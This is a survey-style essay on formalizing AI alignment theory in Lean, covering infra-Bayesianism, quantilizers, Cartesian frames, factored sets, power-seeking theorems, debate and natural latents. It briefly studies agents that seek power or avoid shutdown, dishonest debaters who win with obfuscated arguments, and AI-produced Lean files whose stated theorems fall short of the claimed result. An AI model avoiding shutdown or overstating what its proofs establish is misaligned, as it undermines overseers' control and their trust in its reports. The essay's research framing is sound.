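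Regret bounds show how fast an agent learns. For bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, Kosoy proves that an algorithm's regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The result covers hypotheses defined by suitable linear constraints, including a simplified version of the traffic example. Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to tasks with S states and A actions, played in T episodes of H steps each. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound is H√(S³AT), which grows more slowly with T than the best earlier bound, H²(SAT²)^(1/3).

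These regret bounds would take a lot of work to formalize. Kosoy's thesis has more than 100 pages of appendices, roughly 20 of them on the main upper bound. Appel and Kosoy's proofs use the Hellinger distance between distributions and an estimation method modeled on a prediction market. According to Degenne, Mathlib defined the related Kullback–Leibler divergence in 2025 but contained only a few facts about it, and nobody had yet submitted the other divergences. But the bounds cover finitely many rounds, so they do not need the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem.

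| Target | Already in Mathlib | Still to build |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence with functionals | Hahn–Banach separation, weak convergence, Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem | Infradistributions, separation for sets of affine measures |
| Update rule | Concave and continuous functions | The rule and its basic properties |
| Infra version of disintegration | Markov kernels, as a model for the design | Infrakernels and their continuity conditions |
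| Learnability | Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, compactness of product spaces | Policies, environments, continuity of worst-case loss |
| Regret bounds | Sub-Gaussian random variables | Hellinger distance, online estimation, bandits with credal sets |

Some of the missing material exists outside Mathlib, in work on programs that make both random and unpredictable choices. Reservoir's *Lean Formalization of the Convex Powerdomain* lists a library of nonempty, closed, convex sets of distributions, with a further closure condition suited to program semantics. The library already has a way to chain such sets together, which infrakernels need. *Securing the Foundations of an Intermediate Language for Probabilistic Program Verification* (Bøving and Matheja, 2026) formalizes Markov decision processes with Marion's theorem and characterizes their optimal expected costs. If a policy chooses its action from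 the current state alone and each credal set has finitely many corners, the only choices left are the worst-case choices of distribution from those sets, so the agent's worst-case cost is the optimal cost of an ordinary decision process.

### Which version to formalize

The sources for infra-Bayesianism are harder to work from than *Logical Induction*, which is a single paper. The original proofs are spread over long forum posts, and one installment has eight posts of proofs. Some corrections appear only in edits and comments. For example, the authors removed the first definition in their basic post after realizing they needed a different notion of convergence.

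The main definition has changed too. The first version covered compact spaces and payoffs between 0 and 1, and its sets contained signed measures, which can give outcomes negative weight. The second covers all bounded continuous payoffs on a wider class of spaces and drops signed measures. Appel adopted it after trying for a month to make the first version work with several operations. Later work on related topics uses measures of total weight at most 1 and takes the best case instead of the worst. The notation also varies, with □X standing for the infradistributions on X in the original posts, the credal sets on X in *Fundamentals*, and sets of measures of total weight at most 1 in the work on logic. A formal statement would at least be tied to one version of the definition.

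The functional definition for finitely many outcomes is the easiest place to start. It avoids topology almost entirely, and the definition, the correspondence and the update rule would probably take less work than the existence theorem for logical inductors. Many of the original proofs also use functionals, because proving the same facts about sets would mean checking every condition in the definition. Finite examples are easy to compute. Aryal and colleagues store only the corners of each infradistribution, which is enough because the update creates no new corners before rescaling. But the finite version leaves out infinite histories, so it can't express the learnability theorem.

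*Fundamentals* is a better source for that theorem. It mostly stays with credal sets, and its proofs spell out steps that the original posts skip, though they still need care. One proof mixes up the distance between two histories and the time at which they first differ. A reader also pointed out that the series describes the space of policies as a subspace of a product when it should be a quotient, and the author agreed. Lean would have exposed both mistakes, and they look easy to fix.

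The two papers on regret have the most stable definitions. Appel and Kosoy define credal sets, hypotheses and regret in about a page, without offsets or infinite histories, so their theorems would be easy to state formally, though the proofs are long. Formalizing infradistributions on general spaces would take much more work than formalizing the finite version. Freer's de Finetti project is a reasonable guide to how much.

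The full infra-Bayesian logic is not ready to formalize. Kosoy proposed it as a language for writing down hypotheses, so that an agent could give simpler ones a higher prior probability. Predicates in this logic are sets of measures, and "and" means intersection. The proposed semantics requires intersection to be continuous, but it is not. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the predicates "the outcome is exactly 1/n" and "the outcome is exactly 0" contradict each other for every n. Yet as n grows, the first predicate approaches the second, which is consistent with itself. The failed repair mentioned earlier was meant to fix this discontinuity, among others. The people who attempted it were also unsure what condition to impose on the operation that applies a predicate to an object. A restricted version for finite sets, without predicates about predicates, works and covers their examples. A team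 could formalize that version now, but writing Lean definitions for the full logic would require guessing at parts that researchers have not worked out.

### Relevance and reuse

Infra-Bayesianism grew out of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research program that studies alignment by proving what idealized learning agents can achieve. Regret bounds matter to this program because these guarantees can hold even if no hypothesis describes the world completely.

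At least one open problem in infra-Bayesianism is precise enough to test for relevance. Appel and Kosoy ask whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T, with factors polynomial in H, S and A, in the episodic tasks described above. Stating this problem requires credal sets, decision processes whose transitions are credal sets, regret and polynomial time, but not offsets, the update rule or disintegration. If relevance matters most, a project could therefore formalize credal sets first and leave general infradistributions for later.

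Offsets and lighter measures matter more for problems in which the environment responds to an agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a smaller prize in an open box. *Fundamentals* argues that, in several such problems, infra-Bayesian agents do well where the standard decision theories fail. There is little experimental evidence so far. Aryal and colleagues found that their agent chose correctly at every level of predictor accuracy, but they had given it the accuracy and all the payoffs. Any method that compares whole policies would have made the same choices.

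Credal sets have a much larger audience outside alignment than the update with offsets does. Statisticians have studied worst-case expectations for decades as lower previsions, operations researchers use decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities, and computer scientists use similar sets to verify programs. A well-designed library of credal sets could serve all of them, and it would stay useful even if the learning-theoretic agenda failed. The update with offsets is the most original part of infra-Bayesianism, but it has few users outside the theory so far. A project that stopped at credal sets would therefore keep most of the reusable mathematics, but an agent that updated those sets one distribution at a time would still take the 45 cents in room A.

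## Small results as first projects

A team that starts with infradistributions or logical inductors could work for weeks before finishing a theorem. A team that has never formalized alignment theory may do better to start with a result that takes days, because its first mistakes will then waste less time. A good first project uses finite or elementary mathematics that Mathlib already contains. It comes from one self-contained source and needs few new definitions, since people have to check those by hand. Someone should also want the result formalized, ideally the person who proved it, who can settle cases the paper left vague. Theorems about modal agents, which involve no limits on proof length, meet most of these conditions.

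### Quantilizers

An agent that always picks the action with the highest utility can do great harm if its utility function leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The post summarizes Jessica Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often a human trader would take each one, and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, ranked by utility.

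In the following example, q is 0.1, and profit and harm are in thousands of dollars.

| Strategy | Base probability | Profit | Harm to others | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold index funds | 0.58 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick stocks | 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade with borrowed money | 0.10 | 3 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Corner a market | 0.02 | 9 | 100 | 0.2 |

The top tenth of the base distribution contains all 0.02 of the last strategy and 0.08 of the one above it. Dividing by 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The human trader's expected harm is 0.1 × 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.5. The quantilizer's is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24, just under ten times as much. A maximizer would always corner the market and do harm of 100. The quantilizer's expected profit is 4.2, compared with 1.66 for the human.

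Taylor proved that the factor is never more than 1/q. Let D(a) and Q(a) be the probabilities that the base distribution and the quantilizer give to action a, and let c(a) be its cost, which is at least 0. The quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

the sum of Q(a)c(a) ≤ (the sum of D(a)c(a)) / q.

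This step is just as short in Lean:

```lean
theorem cost_bound {A : Type*} [Fintype A] (D Q c : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
    (hQ : ∀ a, Q a ≤ D a / q) (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) :
    ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ (∑ a, D a * c a) / q := by
  rw [Finset.sum_div]
  refine Finset.sum_le_sum fun a _ => ?_
  calc
    Q a * c a ≤ D a / q * c a := mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_right (hQ a) (hc a)
    _ = D a * c a / q := by ring
```

The theorem doesn't involve utility, so it applies to any method that satisfies `hQ`. It also doesn't need to assume that q is positive. In Lean, D a / q is 0 when q is 0, so `hQ` would require every Q a to be at most 0, which no probability distribution satisfies.

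The bound requires nonnegative costs. Suppose two equally likely actions have costs of 10 and −10. The base distribution's expected cost is 0, but a quantilizer with q = 1/2 that ranks the costly action higher always takes it and incurs a cost of 10. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) extends the theorem to negative costs. If no action's hidden benefit (its negative cost) exceeds b and the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most k/q + (1 − q)b/q. In the example, k is 0 and b is 10, so the limit is 10, which equals the quantilizer's actual expected cost.

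Most of the work is defining the quantilizer and proving that it satisfies `hQ`. Carey sorts the actions from lowest to highest utility and finds a cutoff action. Actions above the cutoff get probability D(a)/q, the cutoff action gets whatever remains, and the others get nothing. A footnote allows tied actions to appear in any order, but the definition identifies the cutoff action only by its utility, which is ambiguous when several actions tie. Suppose four equally likely actions have the same utility and q = 1/2. If the cutoff is the last action in the list, it gets probability 1, twice what `hQ` allows. If it is the first, the other three get 1/2 each, which leaves the first with −1/2.

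A Lean version could avoid this by treating tied actions alike. Let m be the cutoff utility, s the base probability of a utility above m, and t the base probability of a utility of exactly m. An action with utility above m still gets probability D(a)/q, and an action with utility m gets D(a)(q − s)/(qt). These probabilities add up to 1, and they satisfy `hQ` because s + t is at least q. The formalizer could instead define a quantilizer as any Q with the highest expected utility among distributions that satisfy `hQ`. This allows every sensible way of breaking ties, but the formalizer must prove that such a Q exists.

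Zero probabilities matter for Taylor's other main theorem, which states that no strategy has a better guarantee. For a strategy S and base distribution D, let 1/q be the largest value of S(a)/D(a). If all the cost falls on the action with that ratio, S costs 1/q times as much as D. The q-quantilizer never costs more than that, and its expected utility is at least as high as S's. However, S might take an action that has zero probability under D. That action could have any cost without affecting D's expected cost, so Carey treats this case separately. In Lean, the ratio for such an action would be 0, so the action would not affect the maximum and there would be no error message. S could then have a higher expected utility than the quantilizer.

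A comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* argues that this optimality theorem was the important part of Taylor's work, since keeping an AI system close to a safe policy is a common idea. The theorem is also the better pilot. Carey's proof has small slips, such as an expectation over S where the argument needs one over D, that a reader can easily correct but Lean would reject.

### Cartesian frames

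*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents a decision as a table. Given a set W of possible outcomes, a Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that assigns an outcome a · e to each pair (a, e). In the paper's example, a driver values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway at 5 in any weather. The driver then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, which gives a second frame with three rows.

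A morphism from a frame (A, E, ·) to a frame (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a and f. Roughly, it means that the second frame's agent can do whatever the first frame's agent can. Matching roads and weather by name gives a morphism from the driver's old frame to the new one. No morphism goes in the other direction, because the value 6 doesn't occur in the old table.

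Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if merging identical rows and identical columns makes them isomorphic. The paper also defines equivalence using morphisms, and a suitable pilot theorem is that the two definitions agree. The proof involves choosing one row or column from each group of duplicates, which requires the axiom of choice for infinite frames. Stating that two frames are isomorphic is also better than stating that they are equal, because isomorphism is enough and equations between structures that contain types are awkward to work with in Lean.

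All this would probably take a few days. Cartesian frames are the same as Chu spaces, which mathematicians already study, so the definitions could have users outside alignment. Relevance to alignment is harder to establish. For example, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild ask only informally how much misaligned members reduce a group's ability to act successfully.

### Finite factored sets

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) has a more substantial main theorem. Its theory is meant for inferring from statistics which features of a system come earlier in time. Existing methods start with a list of variables, whereas Garrabrant starts with only a finite set of possibilities and considers every way of describing it by independent features.

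A partition divides a set into parts. A factorization is a collection of partitions, each with more than one part, such that if you choose one part from each partition, the chosen parts always share exactly one element. For example, the numbers 0 to 3 can be written with two binary digits. Grouping them by the left digit gives {0, 1} and {2, 3}, and grouping them by the right digit gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}. These two partitions form one of the set's four factorizations. A set of 12 elements has more than 13 million factorizations.

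The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which part an element belongs to. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories share no factors, and one comes no later than another if its history is contained in the other's. Conditional orthogonality applies a similar test inside each part of a third partition.

The fundamental theorem states that two partitions are conditionally orthogonal exactly when they are conditionally independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Independence in just one such distribution is not enough. Let Z record whether the two digits of a two-digit binary number differ. If both digits are fair coin tosses, Z is independent of the left digit. But Z's history contains both digits, so Z and the left digit are not orthogonal, and if the right digit is biased, knowing the left one helps predict Z.

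Garrabrant proves the theorem by turning partitions into polynomials and factoring them. Mathlib has polynomials in several variables, so the proof needs no new branch of mathematics, but formalizing it would probably take longer than anything else about quantilizers or frames. The paper also has good exercises for beginners, including 11 identities about combining the features of two elements, whose only proof is the word "Trivial".

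Some of the definitions are easy to get wrong. Garrabrant writes X ≥ Y when X is the finer partition, while Mathlib treats the finer equivalence relation as the smaller one. The empty set has one factor and a one-element set has none. Mathlib's reviewers usually favor general definitions, but many of Garrabrant's have more than one natural extension to infinite sets. Garrabrant leaves that choice for later, and a pilot should too.

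### Power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves that in many environments most reward functions favor keeping options open. Each environment has finitely many states, a reward for each state, and actions that move the agent from one state to another. The agent maximizes its total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less.

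Since there are infinitely many reward functions, "most" needs a definition. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that Turner and colleagues count the ways of permuting a function's rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and then choose between two other final states. The three final states have rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and nothing else is rewarded. In four of the six orders, the reward of 3 is not in the shutdown state, so a sufficiently patient agent stays on. The general proof uses the environment's symmetry. In this example, whenever shutting down is best, swapping its reward with another final state's makes staying on best.

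A Lean version has to count ties consistently, show that optimal policies exist, and handle agents that never settle in a final state. *RL Theory in Lean* already covers finite Markov chains and their long-run behavior, which may help. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a simpler setting, finite decision trees with utilities only on final outcomes. A project based on it would need no discounting or infinite sums, so it might be the easier pilot.

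Neither choice answers Turner's own objection. In 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post on the theory, calling the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment." Turner objects that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training, and recommends follow-up work on agents that need not be optimal. A team that cares about relevance should start with that work.

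No Lean version of quantilizers, finite factored sets or the power-seeking theorems appears to be public. Someone may have a version in Rocq or Isabelle, so a team should search for one before starting.

### The debate protocol

Google DeepMind's debate project shows what a more ambitious pilot involves. In the original 2018 version of debate between two AI systems, optimal play lets a polynomial-time judge correctly solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But that result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and covers only deterministic arguments. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols that limit the debaters' computation as well as the judge's and allow randomized arguments.

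The theorem in *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* concerns a randomized computation that can consult an oracle, which may stand for human judgment. The debaters argue about whether the computation accepts. An honest debater convinces the judge of the right answer with high enough probability, whatever the opponent does. The theorem requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the oracle's probabilities changes the probability of acceptance by at most K times as much. Without this limit, tiny errors in the debaters' estimates of the oracle's probabilities could change the answer.

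The team had to decide what counts as a computation. It defined randomized computations as programs that query a set of oracles and return probability distributions with finitely many possible outcomes. This avoids both Turing machines and general measure theory. The team measures time only in oracle queries, counting them from the protocol's code. The project does not cover the paper's claims about memory.

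The team also changed the Lipschitz condition. It covers every pair of oracles in the paper, but only pairs that include the actual oracle in the Lean version. This condition is weaker, so the theorem is slightly stronger. A reader who compared only the names of the definitions would miss the change, but the team described it in the project's documentation, along with what they left out. Any pilot can do the same with little effort.

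*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites newer debate protocols, including one from 2025 that aims to stop a dishonest debater from winning with obfuscated arguments. A follow-up project could probably reuse the first project's Lean definitions of oracles and randomized computations.

### Natural latents

In 2025 and 2026 a small alignment conjecture went from a faulty informal proof to a checked one. John Wentworth and David Lorell study when minds that observe different parts of the same system will form the same concepts. Their main mathematical tool is the natural latent. A latent variable is one that nobody observes directly but helps explain what people observe.

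A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a bathroom's temperature, which affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the mirror from your skin. If you can also learn nearly as much about the temperature from either the mirror or your skin as from both, then the temperature is approximately a stochastic natural latent. You can't work out the exact temperature from the mirror, but you may be able to tell whether it is above or below the point where mirrors fog. If you can tell the same thing from your skin, that coarser fact is a deterministic natural latent. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* gives a cleaner example, the bias of a die rolled 2,000 times. Either half of the rolls determines the bias to reasonable precision.

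The errors measure how far a latent is from meeting these conditions exactly. For observed variables X and Y and a latent V, the stochastic error is

I(X; Y | V) + I(V; Y | X) + I(V; X | Y).

The first term is the information that X and Y give about each other to someone who knows V. The second is the information that Y adds about V for someone who knows X, and the third exchanges X and Y. For a latent G that is a function of X and Y, the deterministic error is

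I(X; Y | G) + H(G | X) + H(G | Y),

where H(G | X) is the uncertainty about G that remains for someone who knows X. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* warns that a small value of H(G | X) may not imply other senses in which X nearly determines G, so a formal statement has to use this one explicitly.

If some V has a stochastic error of 0, the possible pairs of X and Y fall into separate blocks. Either variable determines the block, and X and Y are independent within each block, so the block's label is a G with no error. The conjecture is that this extends to approximate cases, with a constant C such that, for any finite X and Y, some G has a deterministic error at most C times the stochastic error of every V.

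Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 and announced their own in August. Its main step replaced V with a resampled version. In the bathroom example, this means drawing a new temperature at random from those that fit the state of the mirror, without looking at the skin. They believed resampling raised the errors by at most a constant factor, and their proof gave C = 9. Their September paper, *Natural Latents*, relied on the result. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood later showed that a step was invalid, and the proof could not be repaired.

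In the summer of 2026, Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to have language models write and prove the theorem in Lean. On August 11, Lorell posted a checked proof with C = 1771 but left out the prose version, considering it unfit for human readers. A reader who had independently formalized the conjecture by hand needed only a little extra code to extend the proof to that formalization.

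Other people, mostly working with AI, then lowered the constant to 698, 517 and 96. Alexis Olson combined several people's work into a new proof that C can be below 7. A computed example shows that C must be greater than 2. The example uses exact fractions and interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors, but it has no Lean proof. A separate Lean proof achieves a constant of 2 in a binary special case.

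Formal proofs make this kind of improvement easier. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), Terence Tao observed that someone can change a constant in a formal theorem and use Lean to find which lemmas need repair. That may explain some of the early progress, though reaching single digits took a new proof.

The errors in these projects were in the theorem statements, not the proofs. One contribution was announced with a bound of 698, but an AI review found that this bound applied to an intermediate theorem and that the main theorems still had 1771. In a version for more than two observed variables, the author read and approved the formal definitions, then realized that they covered latents recoverable from the variables that remain after any one is removed. The intended theorem was about latents recoverable from any single variable. The author later proved bounds for both cases and for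 those in between.

The theorem bounds the sum of three errors, so G could have a larger first term than V and make up for it in the other two. Some participants in the discussion also wanted a stronger result, in which G's first term is no larger than V's and the other two are bounded. An AI-generated counterexample refuted this conjecture. In it, X is a fair coin toss, Y is a copy of X that is sometimes wrong, and V reveals X with probability λ and otherwise reveals nothing.

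V's first term is (1 − λ) times the information that X and Y share. A constant G would keep all of that information, so the stronger conjecture rules it out. For any other G, the second and third terms add up to at least h, the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, while V's add up to only λh. The ratio of these sums is therefore at least 1/λ, which grows without bound as λ approaches 0. The proved theorem still holds because it allows the constant G.

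Another researcher prompted Claude Fable for about two weeks and got what looked like a similar result, then spent one more week trying to formalize it. The model kept finding flaws and fixing them, and the researcher gave up. A success rate based only on published proofs would leave out such attempts.

It is also unclear how much the theorem achieved. In the discussion of the new proof, one participant thought a proof with a constant of 500 would reveal little about the problem if the true constant was near 2. Another, who had spent many tokens but little personal time on the conjecture, did not think it was especially important to the wider research program. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell expected the theorem to underlie nearly all their later work on natural latents. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) reports that by the end of that year their main focus had moved to other questions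 about abstraction.

### Are easy theorems worth formalizing?

One risk is that a team chooses theorems because they are easy to formalize, then presents the checked results as progress on alignment. Nobody doubted the quantilizer's cost bound, and a Lean proof of it would not change anyone's mind about using quantilizers. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. They did best at making a one-legged robot hop, where the theorem offers no guarantee, and less well at video pinball, where the guarantee applies.

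Ondras's theorem on binding commitments may draw the same criticism. It concerns the Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best if both cooperate but cooperating alone is risky. If agents make their commitments through a wrapper, committing to cooperate is never worse than committing to defect. That is hardly surprising once the commitments are binding. It is harder to establish that the wrapper's information about the agents is reliable. Ondras stated this reliability as a formal condition and gave one example that meets it and another that does not. Every pilot should include such pairs of examples, because they show that a definition can be satisfied but is not trivially true.

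Training is a better reason to start small, as long as the team practices the right skill. *Updates*, by gasstationmanager, describes a Lean library of machine-learning theorems, including the convergence of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks. The library's creator is not a machine-learning theorist, relied on AI coding tools, and says the results already go beyond their knowledge of the field. If a newcomer can get proofs this way, a pilot should spend most of its human time on definitions and statements. That focus also suits the field. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal that includes quantilizers, acknowledges that theoretical AI safety currently lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs.

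Catching errors early can also justify a pilot, but only if other work depends on the theorem. Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in the 2025 proof without a proof assistant. Still, if Wentworth and Lorell had tried to formalize the resampling step before announcing the result, they would probably have got stuck, and the September paper would not have relied on the result. A team can look for similar cases by asking researchers which lemma they would least like to lose. The natural latents theorem would have been a good answer in August 2025 but was a worse one a year later, even though AI had made it much easier to prove.

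Even a well-chosen pilot is a poor guide to how much work a large theory will take. Mathlib already has almost everything needed to formalize quantilizers and finite factored sets, so a team that finishes them in a week has not yet had to build a missing prerequisite, get it through review or keep it working as Mathlib changes.

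## Stating theorems formally without proving them

A project could write only a theory's definitions and theorem statements in Lean, put `sorry` in place of every proof, and leave the proofs to AI provers. The argument for this plan is that statements take far less work than proofs, that proofs are getting easier to produce, and that people still have to judge whether a statement means what it should. If all of this is true, a small team should spend its time on statements.

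### Statements, proofs and human judgment

Stating a theorem formally usually takes much less work than proving it. The bounded cooperation project has about 159,000 lines of Lean, but a reader who trusts *Foundation* needs to check only ten definitions and the theorem statements. The difference shrinks when a statement depends on mathematics that Mathlib lacks. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture in geometry relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

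Definitions can also contain proofs. For example, a Lean function that updates an infradistribution has to return an infradistribution, so whoever writes it must prove that the result meets all five conditions in the definition. They could put `sorry` there too, but then every theorem about updating would depend on an unproved claim.

Proofs are getting cheaper. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. These success rates are low because nobody had solved the problems before. Most alignment theorems already have written proofs, so Lean's evaluation problems are a closer comparison. Axiom Prover has solved 264 of those, according to Lean's leaderboard. By November 2026, *Lean for the working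 mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) offered instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could use to verify their own papers.

Formal proofs are getting easier to produce, which is a reason to postpone them, but the same reasoning could apply to formal statements, since AI can write those too. Google DeepMind's Formal Papers already covers thousands of papers in 42 repositories, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*. The case for writing statements now therefore depends on whether they still need human work.

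In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said the Lean code covered the full result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

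Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Their result covers all possible texts, so we can't infer from it how badly an AI system would translate a particular alignment paper. That paper's author can often settle an ambiguity by saying which reading they meant. People may therefore not need to write the formal statements, but somebody who knows the theory has to review them.

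### A criterion that every market meets

The logical induction criterion is a good example of how a statement can go wrong. Let `netWorths T M D` be the set of trader T's net worths in market M, across all days n and all worlds that the deductive process D leaves plausible on day n. Once `Trader`, `Market` and `Sentence` have definitions, the criterion takes only a few lines:

```lean
def Exploits (T : Trader) (M : Market) (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) : Prop :=
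  BddBelow (netWorths T M D) ∧ ¬ BddAbove (netWorths T M D)

def IsLogicalInductor (C : Set Trader) (M : Market)
    (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) : Prop :=
  ∀ T ∈ C, ¬ Exploits T M D

theorem every_market_qualifies (M : Market) (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) :
    IsLogicalInductor ∅ M D := by
  simp [IsLogicalInductor]
```

The theorem is that every market is a logical inductor if the class of traders is empty. This is true because there are then no traders to exploit the market.

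A formalizer could define an empty class by accident. Suppose they call a trader efficient if, for some k ≥ 1, its program writes the strategy for day n in at most nᵏ steps. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the program gets 0 steps on day 0 and can't output anything, which means no trader is efficient. Numbering the days from 1 hardly helps, because 1ᵏ is 1 and the program then gets a single step on the first day. A limit of nᵏ + k avoids the problem.

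A bad deductive process has the same effect. Suppose D contains both φ and not-φ from day 100 on. No world makes both true, so no plausible worlds remain, and all of a trader's net worths come from earlier days. By then the trader has traded only finitely many sentences, so it has only finitely many net worths, and these are bounded above. So no trader in any class exploits any market.

The definition can also be too strict. In Lean, a function from days to strategies need not be computable, so a formalizer who forgets the time limit lets in traders that no program could run. Suppose the axioms leave infinitely many sentences a₁, a₂, a₃, … undecided and independent of one another. Any market that met the criterion would have prices that converge to coherent limits. A trader could then guess "true" or "false" for each sentence, always choosing the guess that gives the lower limiting price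 to the claim that all its guesses so far are right. After k guesses, that limiting price is at most 2⁻ᵏ. For each k, the trader waits until the claim's current price is below 2 × 2⁻ᵏ and buys one share. It spends less than $2 in total, but in a world where all its guesses are right, every share is worth $1 and its gains grow without bound. So no market can meet the criterion, and every theorem that begins "for every logical inductor" is vacuously true.

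### Tests that catch these mistakes

Each mistake makes some expected theorem false, so trying to prove a few consequences can reveal the mistake. A natural test is to check that the criterion excludes a non-example, such as the market described earlier that prices φ at $0.40 and not-φ at $0.45 every day.

| Mistake | Some market qualifies | Prices converge in every logical inductor | The $0.40/$0.45 market fails |
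|---|---|---|---|
| Empty class of traders | Trivially true | False | False |
| Theorems don't require D to stay consistent | True | False | False |
| Uncomputable traders allowed | False | True | True |

The tests have to be as general as the theorem statements they check. If somebody proved the non-example only for one consistent deductive process, the proof would succeed and the second mistake would go undetected.

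A project also needs a positive example. The easiest one has a single atom, which D lists as true on day 0, and a market that prices every sentence at 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Only one world is plausible, and every trade is worth $0 there, so no trader can exploit the market. This short proof works for any class of traders, including the uncomputable ones, so it can't reveal the third mistake. Proving the existence theorem does reveal it, but that is already a substantial project.

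Another test is to have two people write the definitions independently and then prove the versions equivalent, as happened in part with the natural latents conjecture. If one version has an empty class of traders and the other does not, the proof will fail and reveal a market that only one version accepts. This test misses an error that both people copied from the same paper. An easier check, described in the course lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, is to have AI translate the Lean statement back into prose for somebody to compare with the original.

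### What collections of open statements have found

Google DeepMind's collection of open and solved problems shows how often people find such errors when they look for them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports 7,559 formal statements. Of these, 1,642 are open problems, 2,923 are solved ones, and the rest are mostly tests and supporting facts. Contributors have fixed 291 misstatements, or about four for every 100 statements now in the collection. This count is a minimum because it excludes errors that nobody has found.

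At least 83% of these errors were translation mistakes, where the original was accurate and explicit but the Lean version didn't match it. The others include cases where the original left out a convention or was itself wrong. Alignment theories would probably have more errors of those last two kinds, since many of their sources are forum posts that few people have read closely.

People found the errors in several ways. Reviewers with experience in both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every submission. Contributors also prove small facts about new definitions, and such tests and supporting facts make up 36% of the collection. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements. When people inspect its successes, they mostly find misstated problems, so a sudden proof of a famous conjecture is a reason to reread the statement.

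The simplest errors are easy to overlook. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be 0. The formal version of Erdős Problem 124 had an unintended extra hypothesis, but the AI system's proof happened not to use it. For Problem 978, several attempts to formalize it showed that the original question needed more conditions, which it now has.

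The collection has also made later results easier to trust. When OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time, its Lean theorem was already in *Formal Conjectures*, apart from technical changes such as notation, so OpenAI couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit its proof. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof does not match OpenAI's written proof. If they are right, the theorem is still proved, but readers can't rely on the written proof to explain why it is true.

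No comparable count of errors appears to be public for Lean's evaluation problems. They should be easier to state correctly, because they are supposed to need at most about a page of setup beyond Mathlib and preferably have a known solution. But some require the solver to write even the definitions. In one, the solver must define a number called the genus for every suitable algebraic curve, and a geometric object called the Jacobian whose dimension equals the genus. With only that condition, a solver could set every genus to 0 and make every Jacobian a single point, so the problem also requires that maps from the curve to a large family of other objects factor through the Jacobian.

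Alignment researchers could use the same method where they agree on what a concept should do but not on how to define it. They would list the required properties and ask for any definition that has them. A prover might instead show that no definition has them all, which would also be useful. If the list is incomplete, a trivial definition might satisfy it, as would happen for the Jacobian.

### What proofs add

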